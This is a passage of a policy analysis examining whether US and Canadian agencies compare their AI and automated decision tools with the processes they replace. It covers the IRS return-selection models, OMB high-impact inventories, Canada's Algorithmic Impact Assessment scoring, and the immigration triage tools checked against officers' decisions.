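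Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update and did not answer. Justice and Homeland Security together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, including many of those with the most serious consequences for individuals. Immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, when FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still working on its impact assessment. An assessment written that late can't inform the choice between the app and older ways of checking identity.

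Homeland Security published its update in July, and the IRS was later still. In September, the IRS's inspector general recommended that the agency follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The deadline also led to a rare waiver. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at the department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. The department's inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver. The waiver did not cover the impact assessment, so it did not excuse the department from the comparison.

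### Why tools left the high-impact list

If agencies were comparing AI tools with existing processes, some tools would probably do worse than the processes they were meant to replace. Agencies did withdraw or relabel quite a few tools in 2026. The April changes below come from FedScoop's survey, and the July changes come from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

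| Agency | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment | None reported |
| Labor | Any tool below federal standards paused or discontinued (no number given) | Standards not met |
| NASA | Uses that fell short removed | Requirements not met |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired | None reported |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge relabelled not high-impact | None; no reply to questions |
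| EPA | Records management system relabelled not high-impact | None specific to the system |
| Homeland Security | Three high-impact tools retired: a flight-risk score, a résumé screener and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water | None |
| Homeland Security | Licence-plate reader moved back to pilot | None |
| Homeland Security | Mobile identity tool for travellers relabelled | None |
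| Homeland Security | Search tool for visa records relabelled | Not a principal basis for any decision |

No source attributes any of these changes to a tool performing worse than the existing process. Labor and NASA come closest to giving a reason, and "standards not met" could cover a tool that performed badly. But the standards are mostly steps to complete, so a missing step is more likely.

ICE had used its "Hurricane Score" since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases. By 2026 it had seven years of records on who absconded. An agency needs this kind of evidence to compare a score with officers' own judgement, although officers who saw the score may have supervised high scorers more closely and so changed the outcome. ICE retired the tool without explanation. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies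 AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that it probably had not helped in the way ICE intended, but offered this as a guess.

The relabelled tools may matter more than the retired ones, because agencies still use them but no longer have to compare them with the processes they replace. Some of the relabelling looks sensible. Copilot is an office assistant, and the Department of Energy would have trouble naming a decision about a member of the public that it drives. The change to the licence-plate reader looks less sensible, because Homeland Security had reported the tool as operational since September 2025, and a pilot is exempt from the requirements only if it is limited in scale and duration. When the department moved the tool back to pilot, it also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress".

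Readers can find changes like these only by comparing one version of a file with the next. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) at least lists the dates of its updates, but it has no field for a tool's previous label.

### What auditors found at the IRS

A search of the inventories, agencies' compliance plans and the reports of inspectors general and the GAO found no published impact assessment that compares a federal AI tool with the process it replaced. Agencies published about 20 compliance plans in autumn 2025, which mostly describe who reviews what. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), Labor has an impact assessment form, which it keeps in an internal repository. Energy has a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact, and Transportation has a database of such decisions.

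The best public evidence comes from an audit of the models the IRS uses to choose which tax returns to examine. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's independent watchdog, reviewed several of these models. One had entirely replaced staff called classifiers, who went through individual returns by hand to pick out those that might be wrong. The IRS began developing this model in 2017. It learns how the lines of a return normally relate to one another and flags returns that don't fit those patterns.

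IRS managers told TIGTA that the model freed 14 classifiers to examine returns instead. They estimated that the extra examinations could produce about $26.1 million a year in additional tax assessments, or about $1.9 million for each person moved. Contracts for the work cost $7.9 million over about five years, less than a third of the estimated benefit for a single year.

But the $26.1 million measures what 14 people can do with their time, and would be the same whether the model chose better or somewhat worse returns to examine than the classifiers had. If examinations of these returns normally produced $1 billion a year (an invented figure) and the model's choices yielded 2.6% less than the classifiers', the IRS would lose $26 million, almost all of the gain. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models did better than the methods they replaced, and so could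 not readily show that the models were improving its examinations.

The IRS already had a usable baseline in its published "no-change rate", the share of examinations that end without any change to the tax owed. A high rate means examiners are wasting time and bothering people who filed correctly. The IRS commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce these fruitless examinations, a claim about how the new process compares with the old one.

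Testing that claim takes care because examinations that find nothing tend to finish sooner. Suppose that 40 of 100 examinations will end in no change, all within a year. The other 60 will change the tax, but only half of them will finish in the first year. The no-change rate will be 40 out of 70, or 57%, after one year, and 40% once all 100 are finished. An agency that compared a new model's first-year results with its classifiers' completed results would therefore make the model look much worse than it was. The IRS could avoid this by comparing both after the same length of time. It would have been even better to have classifiers and the model each choose some of the returns during the same year, but that became harder once the IRS had given the classifiers other jobs.

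The no-change rate is also an incomplete measure. A model could lower it by flagging returns with small, obvious mistakes while missing large, well-hidden ones. A fair comparison would include the amount of tax at stake and, ideally, a random sample of returns that neither the model nor the classifiers picked.

TIGTA recommended a measurement plan with suitable metrics. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. On the inspectors general's shared website, TIGTA lists recommendations from the report as open.

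Auditors have carried out one real comparison. In 2016 the IRS started using a model to score the returns of tax-exempt organisations, such as charities, and decide which to examine. The GAO compared the results with those of earlier selection methods and found that the model "did not improve change rates", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Returns with high scores were also no more likely to need correcting than returns with low ones. The GAO did this before OMB issued either memorandum, using examination results that the IRS already held. The comparison is therefore feasible, at least where an agency eventually learns whether its choices were right.

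More recent audit work suggests that the IRS would still struggle to produce such a comparison. In 2026, TIGTA examined five high-impact AI uses and found that four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The research office responsible for those checks also compiles the IRS's AI inventory and helped build the model that replaced the classifiers.

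### Unverifiable safeguards or proportionate review

Critics of this record mainly object that outsiders cannot check it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that agencies do not publish their full reasoning when they use exceptions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that HHS's justifications for not calling a tool high-impact were two sentences long. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said that Veterans Affairs gave more detail about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. Friedler acknowledged that the department may be as careful as before, but readers can no longer see whether it is.

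Officials describe the same record as internal review in proportion to the risk, and in their view a short public entry is not evidence that an agency has little internal documentation. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) describes a board of senior executives that oversees a separate AI safety team, which assesses proposed uses. The IRS goes beyond OMB's requirements with a policy that lets its AI leadership override an official who decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. NASA says that all its uses went through an impact assessment, including those it does not label high-impact.

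The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, went further in August 2026. It advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including tools that help evaluate individual applicants, are not high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and that AI alongside human judgement "leads to better outcomes". According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic, the official supplies the real justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but said that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will obviously affect who gets the job.

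OPM's argument depends on how officials behave, which an agency can measure. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, it could have some hiring managers assess applicants with the tool and others without it, then see how much the recommendations change their choices. But OPM's reading exempts agencies from the assessment that might have prompted them to run such a test. Starr's claim about better outcomes is itself a comparison with the previous hiring process.

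Internal review also depends on officials recognising high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration reported none in its inventory. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. Its inspector general later found a pilot, missing from the inventory, for detecting fraud in pandemic relief loans. Managers said this use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

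The IRS could publish the no-change rate for returns that the model chose next to the rate for returns that the classifiers chose, without revealing how either chose them. It already publishes no-change rates by type of return. Officials have good reasons to keep some details private, because knowing what the IRS's models look for would help tax cheats, and TIGTA redacted parts of its own report. But those reasons do not explain why the comparison is missing.

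## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to decide something about a person, or to help an official decide, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results online. US agencies mostly do not publish their comparable documents. In 2025 the Canadian government added a question about how well the existing service performs. The US inventory form has no such question.

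The duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The Secretariat is the department that supports the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. Like OMB's memoranda, the directive is an instruction to officials, not a statute. The Secretariat amended it in 2023 after a third review and held a fourth review in 2024 and 2025.

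### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The biggest exception is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and is exempt under its founding statute. A Canadian version of the IRS model that chooses tax returns for examination would therefore need no assessment. The directive also excludes agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, and national security systems, though the Secretariat encourages departments to apply as much of it to those systems as security allows.

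Within those institutions, it covers more kinds of technology than the US rule. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, including programs that run entirely on rules written by people, which OMB's definition of AI excludes. It does not cover software that only applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because an official applying that criterion would not be using judgement either.

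Canada also has no equivalent of the "principal basis" test that removed so many American tools from the high-impact list. A department must complete the assessment even if the software only gives a score or summary to an officer who makes the final decision. The Secretariat lists résumé screeners among the systems covered, so a department could not use the argument that OPM made for exempting most hiring tools. The requirement also covers pilots whose output contributes to decisions about real clients, but not tests on sample data. A department can therefore try a tool and its officers on the same past cases before any of these duties apply.

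A department that cannot meet a requirement has to ask a government-wide board, the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, for an exception. In the US, an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

The directive applies to systems that departments "developed or procured" after April 1, 2020, and to older ones once a department significantly modifies them. Under the 2023 text, a department that buys proprietary software must ensure the government can inspect and test it for purposes such as audits or court cases. But the text does not require the department to compare bids with its existing process.

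Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, when they publish it. This timing suits systems that departments build themselves, but for a ready-made product the design phase has no obvious beginning. The Secretariat does not tie the first version to the invitation to bid or the signing of the contract, though it does tell departments to consult their lawyers before they buy.

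### The questions about the existing service

The questionnaire used to ask little about why a department wanted automation. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed "Reasons for Automation" and the timing of publication among the issues it covered. *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced new questions on those reasons and required departments to publish their assessments before launch, where previously the timing had been left open.

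Before the 2025 revision, the form required departments to state whether they had considered "alternative non-automated processes" and, if so, why they preferred automation. It mentioned performance targets only as something departments could include when describing the expected benefits. The Secretariat's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the AIA tool*, kept that optional wording. By spring 2025, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had replaced it with three separate questions on current targets, current performance and the change expected from the system.

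The live tool appears to include questions about a baseline. The Secretariat's official page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described this part of the questionnaire in October 2025 as covering "expected performance against performance targets". Departments could still use the previous version until the end of 2025, so some assessments from that year may have no baseline.

| What the department must answer | Form | Strength | What the answer can leave out |
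|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it considered non-automated processes and, if so, why it preferred automation | Older and 2025 | Name the alternatives | Which alternatives it considered |
| What would happen without the system | Older and 2025 | Name the alternatives (carrying on as before) | Any figures |
| Its current indicators, service standards or targets | 2025 | State current performance | Anything the programme has no target for |
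| Its current performance against them | 2025 | State current performance | How it measured that performance |
| How it expects the system to change that performance | 2025 | State current performance, with a forecast | Any test behind the forecast |
| Whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised problems with the existing service | 2025 | State current performance, in words | How common the problems are |

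None of these questions requires a department to test the tool against the existing process (the third strength) or act on the result (the fourth). On the first two strengths, Canada now has a better rule than the United States. OMB's M-25-21 lets an agency describe its existing process without measuring it, while a Canadian department has to report a performance level. Canada also asks about non-automated alternatives, which M-25-21 leaves out, but a department that answers that it considered none does not have to explain further.

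The baseline questions are weak because each programme's existing targets determine what it reports. Suppose the invented benefits office from earlier has one service standard, to decide 90% of claims within 30 days. It now meets that deadline for 70% of claims and expects the tool to raise this to 95%. Those three figures answer all three questions. The office has no target for wrongful denials, so it need not report that its caseworkers wrongly deny 3% of claimants or that the tool would wrongly deny 6%. Many service standards are promises about speed, the area where software most easily outperforms people.

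Other parts of the 2025 questionnaire come close to asking for a comparison but do not require one. Departments must state whether they have assessed the system's performance for clients who differ in, for example, age, race, language or disability, and whether any differences are justified. They do not have to find out whether the tool is more or less fair than the officers it replaces, and it could be either even if it serves some groups worse than others. Departments must also state what share of clients the system will apply to. If the share is below 100%, the remaining clients could serve as a comparison group, especially if the department chose them at random, but the Secretariat asks only whether being left out could harm them.

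The word "current" also causes a problem when departments update the assessment, which they must do on a schedule and whenever the system's scope or functions change. A department that answers the performance question again two years after launch will describe a service that already uses the tool, so anyone who wants the original baseline will need the first published version.

### How the scoring works

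The answers produce a score, which places the project in one of four impact levels. Risk questions add points to a "raw impact score", and mitigation questions add points to a separate total. On the scoring published in October 2025, the risk points come from six areas:

| Risk area | Scored questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
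| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points, 10 for consultations and 65 for safeguards on matters such as data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department earns at least 60 of those points (80%), its risk score is reduced by 15%, but there is no partial reduction for scoring below that threshold.

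A project with 90 of 169 risk points scores 53%, which falls in Level III (51% to 75%, "high impact"). If the department earns 60 mitigation points, the project's score drops by 13.5 points to 76.5, or 45%, which falls in Level II (26% to 50%, "moderate impact"). If the tool rounds percentages to whole numbers, 60 mitigation points would move every project with 86 to 100 risk points from Level III to Level II.

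A change of level can affect who makes the final decision and who must approve the system. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. A Level II system needs neither approval, but the department must still have at least one qualified expert review it.

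A department cannot earn any of the 75 mitigation points by comparing its tool's performance with its staff's, because no mitigation question covers this. It can earn them, for example, by keeping an audit trail or having a process to log when officers override the system. Those are useful safeguards, and override logs would help with a comparison because they record where officers and the software disagreed.

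The comparison questions add few risk points. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code with an explanation of how it assigns points. Each selectable answer has a weight at the end of its label, so choosing "item1-3" adds three points. Written answers have no such weights. The three baseline questions call for written answers, so they should add no points, regardless of the quality of the evidence a department provides.

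Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed assessment of a model for employment insurance, records no points for having considered non-automated processes and none for expecting the system to be "very effective". The department got two points for answering that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner without the model. A department that badly needs its system therefore gets a higher risk score, presumably because it has more to lose if the system fails. Using data from several sources added four points.

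Answering "no" to the question on alternatives may well add points to the score, but it can't add many. The ten scored questions about the project are together worth at most 22 points, or 13% of the total, and most of them have nothing to do with a comparison.

A few points can change the level of a project near a boundary. A project with 84 points scores just under 50% and is in Level II, but two more points would put it in Level III. A selected answer about alternatives could therefore occasionally lead to a requirement for a human decision-maker or a deputy head's approval, though a poor written answer about the baseline could not. No answer to these questions stops a project, because the level determines which safeguards apply, not whether the department may go ahead.

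The Secretariat's instructions weaken the incentive further by telling departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. An office that never investigated a risk can therefore receive a lower impact level than one that investigated and found a problem. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the tool, warned more generally that scores of this kind can add to a system's risks when people make errors or misread them, particularly without good documentation and guidance.

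### An assessment for employment insurance

Departments publish their assessments, including those for immigration tools, so anyone can read their answers. Employment and Social Development Canada wanted its model to deal with a backlog of recalculations. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected employment record, an officer must work out whether the claimant should have received more, less or the same. About 300,000 of these tasks have arrived each year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million.

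The model sorts older claims into three groups by whether it predicts the benefit rate will rise, fall or stay the same. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change and assign officers to the others first.

The department answered yes when asked whether it had considered alternatives without automation. It said it preferred automation because the model "aims to reduce the backlog", easing officers' workload and letting them concentrate on cases with a significant impact. The explanation does not mention any alternative. The department used the same paragraph to describe the public benefits and the expected improvements, and to explain why the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy would be small. The paragraph appears seven times in the document, including once as the project description.

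Instead of using the model, the department could have hired temporary officers, or written a simple rule to close recalculations in which the new record barely differed from the old one. It could also have told officers to start with the claims where the most money was at stake. Any of these might have been worse than the model, but readers cannot tell from the assessment.

The department's only performance figure is 90%, the rate at which it says the model "accurately identifies" claims whose benefits stay the same. This could mean two things. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 recalculations would leave the benefit unchanged. If the model identifies 90% of those, it correctly marks 72,000 claims for closure, but it could also wrongly mark any number of the other 20,000. If instead 90% of the claims it marks are unchanged, one in ten closed claims should have led to a different payment.

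The baseline here would need to account for delay as well as officers' error rate, because the existing process is largely a queue, and an underpaid claimant who waits two years for an officer also loses out. A fair test would fix the number of officer hours and compare how many underpaid claimants get their money when officers take claims in the usual order with how many do when officers follow the model. The department had the workload figures to begin this calculation, but it did not publish how long claimants were waiting or how often a recalculation ended in no change.

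The department acknowledged that the worst case was closing a claim from someone entitled to a higher rate. It nevertheless rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point. The project scored 30 points in total, which put it at Level I, the lowest level, where the directive requires neither peer review nor special approval.

One safeguard, random manual checks by officers on claims that the model expects to stay the same, is better than the rest of the document suggests. It avoids the selective labels problem because the department learns the right answer for a random sample of the claims it would otherwise close unexamined. If officers checked 1,000 of these claims and found 30 mistakes, the department could estimate that about 3% of all claims closed this way were wrong. Publishing that estimate beside the results of the old process would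 provide most of the information needed to compare the two.

### Monitoring and reporting after launch

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to monitor a system's outcomes on a schedule and to publish information on its "effectiveness and efficiency" in meeting the programme's objectives. Only the second duty requires a department to tell the public how a system actually performed, rather than how the department expected it to perform.

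The report does not have to compare the tool with the process it replaced. A benefits office could report that its tool decided 95% of claims within 30 days and leave out that caseworkers had managed 94%. The 2025 questions should make such an omission easier to notice, because the first assessment will contain the old process's performance and the forecast, and readers can compare both with the report. For systems that departments assessed on the older form, readers may have no earlier figures to compare.

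There is little public evidence that departments meet the reporting duty. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page for officials dating from the fourth review, still lists guidance on how to report effectiveness as "upcoming", more than five years after the directive took effect. By then the Secretariat had issued guidance on the directive's scope, on peer review and on completing the questionnaire, the last partly to improve the "consistency and quality" of departments' answers. The directive's 2023 text also required departments to publish the information on whatever website the Secretariat designated, so outsiders could not learn from the directive where to look.

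For the fourth review, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed several repairs:

- Effectiveness reports would go on the Open Government Portal, where the assessments already are.
- Departments would record complaints, unexpected impacts and the occasions when officers overrode the system, and use what they learned to correct problems.
- Testing before launch would cover accuracy. The 2023 text mentioned only bias and other factors that might make outcomes unfair.
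- Peer reviewers would examine the assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system.
- Before launch, a senior official would approve a summary of how the use of the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat.

The October 2025 page for the questionnaire refers to two reporting requirements, up from one in the 2023 directive, so the summary probably remained in the final text. The change to peer review could improve the comparison the most. An outside expert who had to read the employment insurance assessment would surely have noticed that the same paragraph answered six questions. But the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that peer review starts at Level II, and that project was at Level I.

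The proposals did not require a tool to be tested against the existing process or to meet a minimum standard. The Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* asked which uses of automation posed an unacceptable risk and proposed a separate directive listing them as prohibited. Such a list would stop some projects because of what they do, regardless of how well officials now do the same work. The November 2024 draft dropped the directive's own section on consequences, which had let the Treasury Board respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows.

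Critics wanted stronger safeguards, but they did not ask for a comparison with the process being replaced. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI, called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases like those used in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A department could make a sound safety case for its tool without learning whether its officers made fewer mistakes than the tool does.

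## Canada's tools for sorting visa and work permit applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more Algorithmic Impact Assessments than any other part of the Canadian government, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for its minister. The department also goes beyond the assessment questionnaire. Once a tool is running, officers review a sample of the applications it approved, and the department counts how often the officers would have approved them too. This does test the tool against the process it replaces, although agreement with officers is a weaker result than it sounds.

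### How the tools approve and sort

An officer who decides one of these applications must determine whether the applicant is eligible and admissible. Eligibility means meeting the programme's requirements. For example, a visitor must show that they will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security, criminal records and health.

IRCC's tools analyze an application before an officer reviews it. If the application looks routine, the software approves eligibility and passes the file to an officer, who checks admissibility and makes the final decision. An officer reviews every other application in full, and the software only helps decide which officer gets it. The tools cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

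| Tool | Applicants | Start | Who or what wrote the rules for approving eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa | People applying from abroad | 2018 for China and India, January 2022 for all countries | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor record | Visitors already in Canada who want to stay longer | October 2022 | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit (two tools) | Recent graduates and other workers already in Canada | September 2023 | Officers only |

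*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reconstructs how the visitor visa system works, partly from interviews with officials. Rules written by officers first pull out complicated files, such as those with signs of a criminal record. Machine-learned rules then sort the rest into three tiers. The software approves eligibility for Tier 1 applications, which might include one from a returning visitor with a good travel history. Officers decide the applications in Tiers 2 and 3.

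The learned rules come from a decision tree, a program that repeatedly splits past applications into smaller groups, using one characteristic at a time. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's summary of government records, a combination of characteristics becomes a rule if it led to the same outcome reliably enough in the past. The system therefore approves applicants who resemble people officers have approved before.

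The work permit tools contain no machine learning. Staff wrote all the rules from the programme's legal criteria, and IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, lists the tools as not using AI. This affects what a comparison has to prove, because a reviewer can check a staff-written rule against the regulation it applies, whereas the quality of a rule learned from old decisions depends on the quality of those decisions.

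### What the work permit assessment records about the old process

The department's completed questionnaire, *Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations of In-Canada Work Permit Applications*, covers both work permit tools but contains very little about the process they replaced. The department explains that it had a backlog, that processing times "grew beyond service standards" during the pandemic, and that clients complained. It does not give the standards, the processing times or the size of the backlog.

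The department answered "yes" when asked whether it had considered non-automated processes, and this answer added no risk points. It said it had done a SWOT analysis of automation, covering strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and had found that automation would allow "greater improvements in processing speed" and more efficient use of resources. The department does not name the alternatives or say how much better automation would be. It also describes the analysis as covering only permits for recent graduates, although the second tool handles other work permit extensions.

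A SWOT analysis can be a sensible start to a comparison, but it usually just lists considerations. To choose between software and, say, thirty temporary officers, the department would have needed to estimate how many applications each option could process in a month and at what cost. It may have made these estimates without publishing them.

The project scored 52 risk points, which put it at Level II, "moderate impact". The department answered that the stakes of these decisions were very high, but rated the tools' effects on people's rights, health and finances as "little to no impact", because the tools never refuse anyone. That reasoning leaves out the applicants whose files the tools do not approve. The tools could still harm these applicants by speeding up other people's applications at their expense or by making officers more suspicious of them.

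These answers still appear to be current. The Open Government Portal shows a change to the work permit record on November 22, 2024, but several of the department's other records changed the same day, which suggests a routine update. The assessment therefore predates the 2025 questions about current performance.

### The check against officers' decisions

The department's quality check is best documented for the visitor visa system. Nalbandian reports that each day the department gave officers a random 10% of Tier 1 applications to decide in full, without telling them that the software had already approved eligibility, and then compared the two results. The target was 99% agreement, which the system met from its launch until at least February 19, 2020.

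The work permit assessment describes a similar process for monitoring whether officers "make the same positive eligibility determinations as the tools". The assessment includes no results and does not specify whether the officers know what the tool decided. An officer who knows that the software approved a file may be more inclined to agree, and in ordinary processing officers receive a spreadsheet showing how the tool sorted each application.

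A blind, random check is good practice because it would reveal a badly written rule, or one that dishonest applicants had learned to exploit. It also gives an estimate of how often the new process and the old one would reach different results. If the software approves 5,000 applications and officers agree with 99% of a large sample, only about 50 of the 5,000 applicants would have had a different result on eligibility under the old process. Few of the American agencies discussed earlier could provide comparable evidence.

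The software approves every application in Tier 1, so its agreement rate with officers is the share of those applications that officers would also approve. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes routine cases as those "very likely to be approved by an officer". A high agreement rate shows that the tool is selecting such cases, as intended, but not how many it misses.

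Suppose officers would approve 8,000 of 10,000 applications. One tool approves 5,000, including 50 that officers would refuse. Another approves only 500, including five that officers would refuse. Officers would agree with 99% of each tool's approvals, but the first tool leaves 3,050 approvable applications waiting for a full review and the second leaves 7,505.

### Whether officers are the right yardstick

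Agreement between the software and officers shows that they make the same decisions, but not that those decisions are right. If officers tend to believe a certain kind of false job letter, a tool trained on their decisions will probably approve the same applicants, and the check will count those approvals as successes. When the tool's decision differs from the officer's, the check counts the difference against the tool, even if the officer was about to turn away a genuine visitor.

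Officers may also spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, according to internal figures cited by Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

The same problem affects the department's claim, in the work permit assessment, that the check ensures the tools have introduced no bias. At most, the check can show that the tools added none to the decisions in the sample. It would not detect bias that officers already had. This is a concern because in 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in low approval rates for study permits, which had fallen as low as 27% for French-speaking African applicants. These tools do not approve study permits, but the same department decided those applications.

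Bias could also enter through the choice of which applications count as routine. A tool might approve 60% of applicants from one country and 20% from another, with officers agreeing 99% of the time in both groups. The second group would wait longer, but the agreement rate would not show this. IRCC can check for such gaps by citizenship but not easily by race, because none of its application forms asked about race or ethnicity in June 2024, according to an official cited in *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), a comparison of immigration systems.

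IRCC would probably reply that officers' decisions are the legal standard. Under Canada's immigration statute, a person becomes a temporary resident if "an officer is satisfied" that they meet the conditions, which include leaving on time. Nobody has a set of correct answers for that judgement, so a tool that decides as officers do applies the law as well as can be expected. The department has also made a director general answerable for the visitor visa system's approvals. This senior official approved the officers' rules and is the decision-maker of record for every automated approval of eligibility.

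This is a good reply for close calls, where two reasonable officers might disagree without either being wrong, but it is less convincing as a general defence. The Federal Court can overturn an officer's refusal as unreasonable, so the law does not treat officers as infallible. Courts rarely review approvals, the only decisions the tools make, because applicants have no reason to challenge a visa they were given. The statute also lets electronic systems make decisions, so having the legal authority to decide does not show that a person or system decides well.

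The department could strengthen the check without giving up its legal position. It could have two officers independently decide each sampled application, to find out how often officers agree with each other. A tool that agreed with officers 99% of the time would look very good if officers agreed with each other 97% of the time, but less good if they agreed 99.9% of the time. Senior officers could then review the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the software.

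For visitor visas, people's behaviour after admission provides some evidence that does not depend on officers' opinions. Nalbandian reports that IRCC tracks "adverse behaviour" by people it has admitted and reconsiders its use of the model based on the results. Publishing those results beside the agreement rate would help, particularly for Tier 1. Almost everyone in that tier gets in, so the selective labels problem is much smaller than it would be among applicants whom officers often refuse.

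### What the peer reviewers examined

For Level II projects such as these, departments must publish the expert review or a summary of it. Schwarzmann counted 22 published assessments across the Canadian government in September 2024, ten of them from IRCC, but only three published peer reviews.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visitor visa system in 2018 and called its methodology "excellent". The review predates both the directive and the system's extension from two countries to the whole world. IRCC acknowledges in *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the review does not cover everything in the directive. Nalbandian objects that the government was in effect assessing itself.

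Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, reviewed the visitor record tool, and IRCC published a summary of the review with the assessment. The portal entry for the work permit tools mentions only the assessment results.

More is public about a related tool for work permits under International Experience Canada, a youth exchange programme. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the tool using documents that IRCC supplied. In the published summary, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, they call it "highly accurate" but give no figure and do not say what they measured accuracy against.

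They had no significant concerns about deploying it, but they asked for a clearer plan for checking it and worried that officers might be too lenient with applicants whose eligibility the software had approved. IRCC responded by specifying who was responsible for the checks and describing a random sample that staff would assess in full twice a week. It also raised the opposite risk, that officers might refuse more of the applications that the software had not approved.

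The check against officers cannot detect that second danger, because it samples only applications that the software approved. To look for it, the department could use its existing records to run the tool's rules on applications from before the launch, pick out those the tool would have left for officers, and compare their refusal rate with the rate for applications left for officers today. The comparison would have to allow for changes in immigration policy and in who applies.

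### Speed and approval rates

The department has published one comparison of speed. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), an IRCC briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that eligibility assessments for routine visitor visa applications were 87% faster with the system. This covers one step for the easiest applications. If routine applications were 40% of the total and eligibility took half of an officer's time on each application (both invented figures), the department would save about 17% of officers' time. That would still be useful, but applicants cannot tell from the 87% figure whether they will wait less.

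The department expects everyone to benefit, because officers freed from routine work can turn to the harder applications. That is plausible, but depends on what happens to the officers and how many people apply. Comparing waiting times for non-routine applications before and after the tools were introduced would test it, but neither the work permit assessment nor the launch notices for the visitor record and work permit tools include such a comparison.

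The daily sample could provide a better comparison for routine applications than before-and-after figures. The department randomly chose which Tier 1 applications got a full review, so it could compare their processing times with those of the rest, provided officers did not prioritize the sampled ones.

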